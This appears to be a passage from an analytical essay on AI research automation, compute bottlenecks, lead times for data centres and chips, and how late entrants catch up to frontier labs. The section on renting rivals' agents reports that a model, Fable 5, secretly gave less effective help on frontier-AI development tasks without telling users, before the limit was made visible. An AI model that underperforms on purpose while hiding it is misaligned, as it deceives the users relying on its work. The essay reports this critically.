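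OpenAI similarly announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. Like Anthropic, OpenAI defined its own milestone and judged whether it had met it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI wants to have an AI researcher by March 2028. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and concludes that this evidence is insufficient for forecasting where automation will lead.

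### From busier agents to faster progress

The work that AI doesn't do limits how much it can speed up a project. If AI does 55% of the work twelve times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes about twice as fast. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, the project would go only 2.2 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has already run into it, because engineers could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

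Later figures from the company are consistent with this. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August 2026 the agents directed by individual employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

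This helps explain why employees report much larger gains than the company as a whole achieves. METR's investigation at Anthropic found progress at about twice the earlier pace, but in informal polls and interviews, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Both figures could be correct if the model made a little over half of the work twelve times as fast. It is also quite likely that employees overestimate their gains, which would explain the gap too. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small and people are badly calibrated when they answer such questions.

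Estimates of the overall speed-up rose during 2026. In June, Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos 5, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, that it saw no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Mythos 5 was above the company's long-run trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. If acceleration were compounding, that gap should have widened. By September, according to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times. METR's figure in November was 1.9 times. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

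Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI risk, had predicted a much smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the results show that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

These estimates show that the loop exists, but not that it sustains itself. A lab that moves from one steady speed to twice that speed grows exponentially both before and after the change. To show growth that runs towards a date T, METR would have to find a second doubling of speed that took less time than the first. The rise from "no sustained doubling" to 1.9 within five months is suggestive, but the estimates use overlapping data and different methods. METR also warned that its index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look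 larger than it is. But METR also said that automating more of the research could speed up progress further, and it saw no significant bottleneck to this. Zvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to a runaway loop is that AI research is experimental. A million tireless researchers would have plenty of ideas, but they would have to test them on the same chips as before. Epoch AI has made this argument with a formula that economists use for factories, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets it out in order to answer it:

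Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed at which AI software improves, K is research compute, and L is research labour, whether from people or AI systems. α is the weight on the compute term, which Davidson sets to one half. ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Y, K and L are scaled so that each equals 1 today.

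If ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as labour grows. The labour term disappears, and the speed can't rise above 2^(−1/ρ) times K, however many researchers there are and however clever they are. If ρ is zero, the formula turns into the square root of K times L, and there is no ceiling. (This is the assumption behind the earlier example of the skilled lab and the rich beginner, in which quadrupling compute doubled research speed.)

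Epoch AI cites an elasticity of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum speed about six times today's. Davidson reports that estimates of ρ elsewhere in the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, implying a maximum between roughly 2 and 100 times today's speed. Hardly any of this evidence comes from AI research. In rough data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, the elasticity depends on what counts as the scarce input. It is about 2.6 if the input is compute in general, which means labour replaces compute easily, but close to zero if the input is the number of experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which means extra researchers are almost useless without extra chips.

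Present evidence from Anthropic can't settle the matter either. Under the formula, a speed-up of 1.9 with fixed compute requires 3.6 times the research labour if ρ is 0, 4.0 times if ρ is −0.2 and 4.5 times if ρ is −0.4. Estimates of how much labour the agents add are far too rough to tell these cases apart. The values of ρ lead to clearly different speeds only when labour has grown much further. METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but compute was still growing, so the finding doesn't show what would have happened with a fixed number of chips.

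### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, partly because of weaknesses in the economic estimates. The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by perhaps a factor of two, but the argument extends them to changes of a thousandfold or more. They measure the effect of hiring more factory workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. They also mostly cover a year or so, and businesses given more time find ways to use whatever has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days.

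Davidson's more fundamental objection is that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, so the number of experiments isn't fixed. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many experiments of the same capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the biggest models count, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

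That is a good argument against a very strict bottleneck but a weaker one against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers and their funding grew over the same ten years and could have hidden the effect.

Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings are implausibly low. He expects that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold. They could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the software. His evidence is mostly his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews in which researchers' estimates of the possible speedup ranged from twofold to twentyfold.

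Despite raising many objections, he gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without extra hardware. That leaves a substantial chance that compute stops the loop early.

### When the loop favours chips

Davidson considers values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 fairly similar until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. For two competing labs, though, the differences matter earlier. Imagine that one lab has today's compute and models good enough to supply a thousand times today's research labour. A rival has three times the compute, but its weaker models supply only a hundred times today's labour. The formula gives these speeds, as multiples of today's:

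| ρ | Maximum speed on today's compute | Lab with better models | Lab with more chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 32 | 17 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 | 13 |
| −0.4 | about 6 | 4.9 | 9.8 |

If labour can replace compute well, the lab with the better models progresses almost twice as fast and its lead grows. If the substitution parameter is −0.4, the lab with more chips is twice as fast, because a tenfold advantage in labour adds little when both labs have more ideas than they can test, while tripling compute triples the maximum speed. The ranking reverses somewhere between 0 and −0.2, within the range Davidson considers most likely.

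The claim that a late entrant can't catch up assumes both that AI can do AI research and that good models can make up for a shortage of chips. If they can't, automated research most helps the lab with the most compute, and a late entrant with more chips could overtake an early one. Anthropic seems to expect compute to matter most in the end. It writes that if AI systems could build their own successors, the pace would depend entirely on the availability of compute, or on how quickly the systems found ways to use it more efficiently. AI agents also need chips to run, so an entrant with too few chips would have fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments.

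### Renting a rival's researchers

At first, an entrant has no frontier coding agents of its own. Leicht expects most workers at a frontier developer in 2027 to be AI agents, and calls access to them the hardest part of recruiting for his proposed project. He budgets $3 billion for foreign agents over the first 18 months, well under 1% of the total cost. The sum is small because he doubts that money is the obstacle. The project would be buying the agents from the companies it wants to catch up with.

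Anthropic has already acted on this conflict of interest. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would give less effective help with requests aimed at frontier development of large language models such as Claude. Users would not be told when this happened. The examples were systems for the first and largest stage of training, software that spreads training over many chips, and AI chip design. In the original text, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in a June 2026 post, Anthropic justified the limits by citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

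Secrecy caused most of the anger. A developer whose training code didn't work couldn't have known whether the problem was too hard for the model or its help had been deliberately limited. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the policy "appalling". Anthropic apologised within days and made the restriction visible, but kept it. A flagged request now either goes openly to a weaker Opus model or is refused with a reason.

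The restriction was still in place in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists chip design, infrastructure for distributed training, and low-level software for certain non-standard chips among the blocked tasks. Blocking the last of these could inconvenience an entrant that can't get Nvidia's products and has to use others. Anthropic gives safety as its reason, saying it doesn't want to speed up developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing models, so the restriction also protects its business.

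For now, these limits probably slow an entrant only slightly. They cover a narrow set of tasks, for which Opus is a strong substitute, and the entrant can use the best public model for all its other programming. Other developers may not impose such limits. Leicht suggests that OpenAI might sell a large contract for coding agents to look more welcoming than Anthropic, or that the entrant could offer to run the agents on its own chips. But the June cut-off showed that an entrant can lose access to all foreign agents overnight for reasons unrelated to it.

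Lack of access to models that labs don't sell is a bigger handicap for entrants. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Employees said the best internal model made them twice as productive as they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. These are rough self-reports, but they suggest that even an entrant with unrestricted use of Fable would have clearly worse tools than Anthropic's staff. The entrant also couldn't copy how the staff work, because Anthropic redacted what drives the speed-up. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says this was to avoid "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

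Leicht argues that an entrant escapes this dependence once it has built good agents of its own, but that a permanent follower will never have agents good enough to keep up. The second claim is too pessimistic if the follower has as many chips as the leader, because it then gets each generation of agents one lag later and falls no further behind in months, even if the ratio grows. He is more convincing about what happens when leaders stop sharing. In the earlier example, a follower had a lag of three months if it could use the leader's latest agents and six if it had to wait for its own. Withholding the best models would move followers towards the longer lag, and those without enough chips to run their own agents would fall further behind every month.

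## How long it takes to obtain compute and train a model

Even an entrant with free use of the best coding agents needs money, staff, chips and electricity before it can train a model. It can work on several of these at once, so the total time depends on the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence, which project planners call the *critical path*. The entrant can finish sooner only by shortening that chain.

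An entrant must finish two jobs before its main training run can start, and it can work on both at once. One is building a working cluster, which means paying for a site, a power supply, buildings and chips. The other is learning how to train a large model, which the entrant does by hiring researchers and running experiments on rented chips. After the main run, the entrant does *post-training*, which turns the raw model into one that follows instructions and uses tools, and then tests and releases the model.

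### Lead times by scale

Epoch AI breaks down the wait for compute by the size of the investment:

| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
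| Upgrading a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip plant | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The first row covers renting a few hundred to a few thousand chips for weeks or months, which is enough for a training run of about 10^24 operations. xAI used roughly 500 times as many operations to train Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, so the compute a company can rent instantly is not enough to train a frontier model.

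Epoch concludes that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. A straight line through the midpoints of the table gives the same result, although a later passage in the same article gives eight months. The text also gives one to three years for a very large data centre, while the table gives two to three. These estimates are informed guesses, too rough for an entrant to plan to the nearest quarter.

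Epoch predicts that lengthening lead times will slow progress at the frontier itself. Investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They fund one step, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. The bigger the step, the longer they wait. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, and Epoch expected longer lead times to delay this to around 2035. Such a slowdown would help entrants, but it isn't visible yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A government that commits all the money at the start could skip the pauses between steps, but it would still have to wait for construction.

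### Money

Lenders now pay for chips and buildings that a lab could not afford from its own income. Anthropic announced a $50 billion buildout in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Separate companies borrow the money, own the chips or the buildings, and repay the lenders from Anthropic's rent. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic installs more of these chips, promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders with that promise and priority in repayment accepted 5.75% interest on the largest loan, while those with neither wanted 8.5%.

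An entrant without customers has no revenue with which to promise rent, so it needs a guarantor from the start. If the guarantor is a government, the entrant must wait for the government to decide, and taxpayers bear the loss if the project fails. Borrowing without a guarantor adds 2.75 percentage points of interest, or $1.2 billion a year on $44 billion, about the cost of a gigawatt campus. Lenders may not offer a newcomer enough on those terms, since even Anthropic got only $4.5 billion of its chip financing that way. The Information describes capital, not compute, as the primary bottleneck of the whole buildout, which doesn't fit Anthropic's experience but may well fit a newcomer's.

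### Sites and power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) uses satellite images and permits to track the construction of the largest American data center campuses. They take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, though some of the later dates are still projections. Epoch estimates that they cost about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment.

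The count starts when someone clears the land, so it can leave out months or years of looking for a site, applying for permits and requesting a grid connection. But a lab can start training before the campus is complete. Epoch forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater would open in March 2026 and the last in September 2027. Announced dates can also mislead because campuses open in phases. Epoch expected a first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to be running in January 2028, whereas Quartz (2026) reports that the two-gigawatt first phase will be complete by 2030.

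Companies can build faster by using tents or prepared sites. Meta needed two to three years for each of its first data-centre buildings in New Albany, Ohio, and then put chips in tents outside, which halves the time, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack paid five developers at once, who brought sites with power connections, permits and equipment. Epoch AI points out that an empty field is no substitute for such a site. Once the roof is on, Epoch AI allows 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network.

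Electricity supply is harder to speed up. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, avoids part of the wait by starting on gas generators on site and connecting to the grid later. To copy this, an entrant needs a gas supply, turbines and a regulator that lets it run them. It also needs to be in a country that generates enough power. Epoch calculates that the 30 gigawatts American AI data centres may use by late 2027 would equal 90% of the UK's average power generation and half of France's. One gigawatt is therefore about 3% of British generation and under 2% of French generation. A mid-sized country can supply a one-gigawatt campus, though delivering that much power to a single place may need new lines.

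The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) lists grid capacity, connection queues, permits and public opposition among the obstacles that could limit a European buildout, no matter how strong the political will is. The EU announced in 2025 that it would at least triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. OpenAI tripled its own in 2024 and again in 2025.

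### The chip shortage of 2026

The first developers of large language models could draw on plenty of spare chip-making capacity, whereas an entrant in 2026 has to compete for every chip. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that before ChatGPT, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could easily switch their plants to AI designs.

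The largest competitors already hold much of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest is already in use, running smaller labs' models, video generators and the systems that choose advertisements, so it isn't spare capacity that a newcomer could rent. The leaders' share is also growing. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep expanding a third faster than the world total, their joint share will double in two and a half years.

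Analysts usually count compute in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million of these equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Based on Epoch's figures for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, an entrant would need about 1.4 gigawatts of servers, costing more than $60 billion, to match what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

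AI chip rents rose in 2026, even though chips ought to lose value as they age, which shows how tight the market has become. In October 2025, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* had relayed a forecast by the software company Cast AI that AI chip prices would soon fall sharply. According to Silicon Data's figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), the hourly rent of an H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, and that of a B200, a Blackwell chip, from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Using data from another provider, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* later gave increases since January of 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200. The two providers probably track different contracts, since otherwise B200 rents would have almost doubled in a few weeks.

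At $3 an hour, 100,000 H100s cost about $2.6 billion a year, roughly $900 million more than at $2 an hour. Supply is a bigger problem than price, because hardly anyone has that many H100s to spare. Cast AI says cloud companies buy chips up to three years ahead and sell the capacity before it exists. A customer can avoid the wait only by taking over a cluster that is already running. Anthropic did this in 2026 by renting xAI's Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year.

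Buying chips doesn't avoid the shortage. The chips need special memory, and the research firm TrendForce, cited in The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, expects memory to stay scarce through 2027. More chip plants would help eventually, and they would not be hard to pay for. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could have covered three years of investment by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. But the equipment for an upgraded plant takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install it and reduce the share of faulty chips. A plant started from scratch today will contribute little before 2031.

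Some buyers can't get chips at normal prices. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this. A rack of its B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. The quota may help entrants from other countries. A data-centre operator in Singapore complained that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, and a European or Japanese project could fill that gap. The project would still depend on American permission. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let the Commerce Department license remote use of American technology, including rented chips.

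### Hiring and experiments

The entrant can hire and learn while contractors build its data center. Money speeds up hiring. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Capital and Industry*, a 2025 essay on investing in AI. A newcomer can recruit a few such people within months, but it can't buy the experience of having worked together, and new colleagues need time to learn whose code to trust.

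Renting more chips speeds up experiments somewhat, because researchers can test many ideas at once. The speedup is limited because the result of one test often determines what the next should be, and some faults appear only at large scale. When Meta trained its language model OPT on 128 machines, something broke and needed repair at least every day or two. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) mentions such failures as a reason to keep runs short. They are also a reason for an entrant to practise first with a few medium-sized runs on rented chips. Waiting for the new campus before starting to practise would needlessly add a year of learning to the schedule.

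### Why training runs last less than a year

Sevilla and colleagues explain why an entrant short of chips can't compensate by training on a small cluster for several years. Suppose a lab has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it buys hardware and starts immediately, it can train for longer, but only with today's chips and methods. If it waits, it has less time to train but makes more progress per hour because chips and methods have improved.

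Let L be the length of the run in years and g the yearly rate at which hardware and algorithms together improve. The effective compute the lab has accumulated by its deadline is then proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

Starting slightly earlier increases L but locks in older technology, which the second factor measures. The product is largest at L = 1/g.

Epoch AI has since updated the inputs and now assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. The rate g is the sum of the natural logarithms, 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, so the best length for a run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty about the inputs gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. In the original calculation, hardware progress alone allowed a run of 3.6 years, so better algorithms account for most of the limit. If the lab can add new chips during the run but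 cannot change its training method, the 2022 inputs give about ten months.

Training for less than the ideal time reduces effective compute fairly little. A lab that starts about four months late and trains for half the ideal time still gets 82% of the maximum effective compute, provided it uses the newer technology. An entrant whose researchers aren't ready therefore loses little by letting them experiment for a few more months.

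Waiting to start training can even let an entrant finish sooner. A model that would take four months to train on 100,000 chips would take 16 months for an entrant with 25,000. If the entrant waits four months and algorithms improve at Epoch's rate, training the same model would take about 11 months, and the entrant would finish nearly a month earlier than if it had started immediately.

Frontier training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. If that trend continues, they will reach the limit on training duration around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs. Once runs stop getting longer, the leaders will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

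The theory describes the limit on training time better than it describes what developers do. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that the lengths of past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the calculated limits, but that the data don't support the model of how researchers decide and two of its assumptions are false. A reply defending the original calculation accepts that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later, but still expects the maximum to be about a year. The theory also leaves out customers who rent chips. They do best to rent a great many for a short time just before the deadline, which requires enough spare chips on the market.

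### After the main run

With more chips, a lab can run more tests and some of its post-training in parallel. Extra money helps less when engineers find a fault, because they then have to repeat training and tests in order. A lab can start testing during post-training, but it may have to redo the tests on the final version. A government that wants the model for its own use can skip the public release.

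A company with customers needs chips to serve them as well as to train its next model. Even the leading companies run short. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how they limit heavy users and steer simple questions to smaller models. An entrant that has planned only for training will have no chips to run its finished model.

### Can incumbents copy first?

*Capital and Industry* argues that the contenders at the frontier are already set, but that an outsider might still win in a few ways, such as with a new architecture that cancels the incumbents' advantage in capital. A commenter on LessWrong, where the author cross-posted the essay, thinks even that would fail, because any technique worth having works better with more compute. According to the commenter, a newcomer with the budget of a country needs one to two years to turn its money into a comparable cluster,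 and by then the incumbents have rebuilt its idea at a larger scale. The commenter put a one-gigawatt campus at about $45 billion and concluded that this cost already shut out almost all potential entrants in 2025 and 2026.

The commenter's example is reasoning models, which every major developer adopted soon after OpenAI introduced them. DeepSeek copied o1 in four months. If incumbents copy a newcomer's idea that fast, and the newcomer needs 12 to 24 months to get its compute, it has to keep the idea secret for 8 to 20 months after it starts to build. That is difficult for a start-up that has to show investors why it deserves $45 billion.

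The argument fails if the newcomer gets its compute before it reveals the idea. It might rent a finished cluster, belong to a company that owns one, or have government funding that doesn't require a public demonstration. The argument also fails if the idea can't be copied quickly because it depends on private data or special hardware, or if the incumbents don't believe in the idea and have committed their chips to something else. And a newcomer that only wants a good-enough model could succeed with an idea that cuts the compute for today's best model by a factor of a hundred, even if OpenAI used the same idea to build a better one.

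DeepSeek also weakens the commenter's argument, because it copied quickly with far less compute than the company it copied. An incumbent can scale up a newcomer's method, but the newcomer can also copy the incumbent's and stay within a few months of it. So the argument is good evidence that a clever idea alone won't get an entrant past the leaders, but weak evidence that the entrant can't follow them.

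### Two sample schedules

The table combines the steps for an entrant that wants to train on its own one-gigawatt campus. The construction times, 12 and 43 months, are the shortest and longest in Epoch's range. The times for funding, hiring, experiments and everything after the main run are assumptions.

| Step | Optimistic case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | months 0–3 | months 0–9 |
| Site, power, buildings and chips | months 3–15 | months 9–52 |
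| Hiring and first rented chips | months 0–3 | months 0–12 |
| Experiments and practice runs | months 3–15 | months 12–30 |
| Main training run | months 15–19 | months 52–61 |
| Post-training, testing and release | months 19–22 | months 61–67 |

In the optimistic case, the campus and the researchers are ready at the same time. Building the campus in four months, as xAI did with its smaller first Colossus, would not produce the model any sooner, because nobody would know how to use the campus yet. The optimistic case also requires a site that already has permits and a power connection, and chips that arrive on time despite a shortage, and few entrants will have both.

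In the slow case, the researchers are ready at month 30 and the campus at month 52. They could use the 22 months between for more experiments, but they would spend most of that time waiting. If the entrant rented a comparable cluster at month 30, it would finish at month 45 instead of 67. Training on the first phase of its own campus would mean using fewer chips, but it might save a similar amount of time if that phase opens as far ahead of the rest as Microsoft's was meant to.

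### When a shortage of compute looks like a shortage of time

A working cluster at the start would have saved the slow project those 22 months, so for that part of the schedule, "we need more time" and "we need more compute" describe the same problem. People in the project would probably say that they ran out of time, since they already had the money, the staff and a contract for the chips. In the optimistic project, a working cluster at the start would hardly have helped before month 15 because the researchers still had to learn the necessary skills, so that wait was strictly a shortage of time.

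A compute shortage can also look like slow training. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* warns that without bigger sites, companies would have to stretch runs over several years. The cause of that delay would be a lack of chips and power. Since runs much longer than a year waste effort, a lab short of compute would more likely settle for a smaller model, and the shortage would reduce quality instead of lengthening training.

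Delay can also leave an entrant short of compute. Suppose the optimistic entrant starts work on a campus planned to match the largest in the world at that time. If the capacity of the largest campus keeps doubling every seven months, the entrant's campus will have less than a quarter of that capacity when it opens 15 months later, even though the entrant bought everything it planned to buy.

Converting chips into months this way assumes that a buyer who waits will eventually get them. That is true when the delay comes from long contracts, memory shortages or slow grid connections, and a buyer can often pay to get chips sooner. It isn't true of an export ban. A Chinese lab can pay almost five times the normal price for a smuggled rack or look for a data centre abroad that has room under the quota, but as long as the ban lasts, waiting won't let it place an ordinary order.

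## Shortcuts that let a follower catch up sooner

A lab under an export ban can't shorten the wait for chips, but it may be able to make do with fewer. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers three ways labs under a ban could make up for such a deficit: inventing better methods than the leaders, copying theirs, and training on the outputs of their models. A shortcut narrows the gap only if it saves the follower more than it saves the leader. If a method halves the compute everyone needs, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth.

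### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips can encourage invention. A lab with small training runs loses little when a risky idea fails, while a leader whose runs are many times larger has good reason to stick to proven methods. DeepSeek, for example, developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, and GRPO, a way to train a model by trial and error that requires less computation.

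Ho still expects leaders to invent at least as fast as followers. Testing an idea takes compute, especially to find out whether it works at large scale. Some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, also save more compute the larger the model is. Google and OpenAI developed modern Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models. Ho grants that coming up with these ideas may not have required much compute, but the labs that did so had a lot of it. Leaders can also copy a follower's invention, and most Chinese labs make that easy by publishing their best models.

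### Copying what already works

Copying lets a follower skip much of the research needed to find out what works. Ho gives the example of RoseTTAFold, which a small academic team built within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, a similar DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The team knew the broad design of AlphaFold 2 but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the training compute and scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 made better use of its compute overall.

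Reasoning models spread in a similar way. DeepSeek and other labs followed OpenAI's o1 within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many, though Ho calls the o1 figure speculative. Ho also reports hearsay, which he finds plausible, that Anthropic had its own version about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

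But even a lab that learned every detail of a new model on release day would have to train its own. If that takes three months, the leader gains another three months. Working out the details also takes time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what they need to know. Economic research on knowledge that leaks between companies also suggests a moderate effect. Ho cites one estimate that a company's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology spend 10% more on research. He admits that market value isn't directly comparable to compute, but an effect of that size seems unlikely to replace nine tenths of a lab's chips.

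Leaders can slow copying by publishing less, though OpenAI's silence about how o1 worked bought it only a few months.

### People and training data

Researchers who change jobs know things that outsiders can't learn from using a model, such as which ideas failed. Hiring them ought to help a follower more than a leader, because the leader usually keeps the knowledge when an employee leaves. But researchers, especially those at universities, also move to the labs with the most compute, and those labs pay more. According to Ho, a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After he adjusts for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

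A wealthy state project could match those salaries but may have more trouble finding people who want to come. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing number stay there to work. Few other countries have such a pool to draw on. No one knows how many months a good hire saves, and the closed compartments that Leicht describes would reduce that number.

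Training data gets cheaper for those who wait. AI companies buy specialised datasets and *environments*, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks and receives a score. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, leading labs pay a premium for the newest ones, and sellers often offer them to others far more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk imagines two identical labs, one of which waits and pays a tenth of the price. That lab gets the same training result and can spend the difference on something else. (The tenth is an illustration, not an observed price.)

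The discount on environments saves the follower money but not time. The follower has to stay a few months behind to get the lower price, and its model uses as much compute in a cheap environment as in an expensive one. A lab short of cash might spend the savings on chips, but an entrant with plenty of money would probably do better paying full price. Leaders could end the discount by buying exclusive rights to the environments.

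### How distillation works

Distillation probably saves more than any of these. In the original technique, from 2015, a small *student* model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger *teacher* assigns to every possible continuation of a text. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough for this, so outsiders send the teacher many questions, save the answers, and train the student to produce similar ones. The most useful answers include the *reasoning trace*, the working a model writes out before it answers, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result. Developers also use teachers to grade a student's work and to clean up existing data. Distillation is not improper in itself, and labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions.

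A student needs surprisingly little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words), to distil R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Ho gives these results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
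| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each.

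Distillation works much better for MATH than for GPQA. The smallest distilled model gets 84% of MATH problems right but only 34% of GPQA questions, where guessing would give 25%. To reach a given score, distilled models appeared to need at least a hundred times less compute in the first and largest stage of training for MATH, but only several times less for GPQA.

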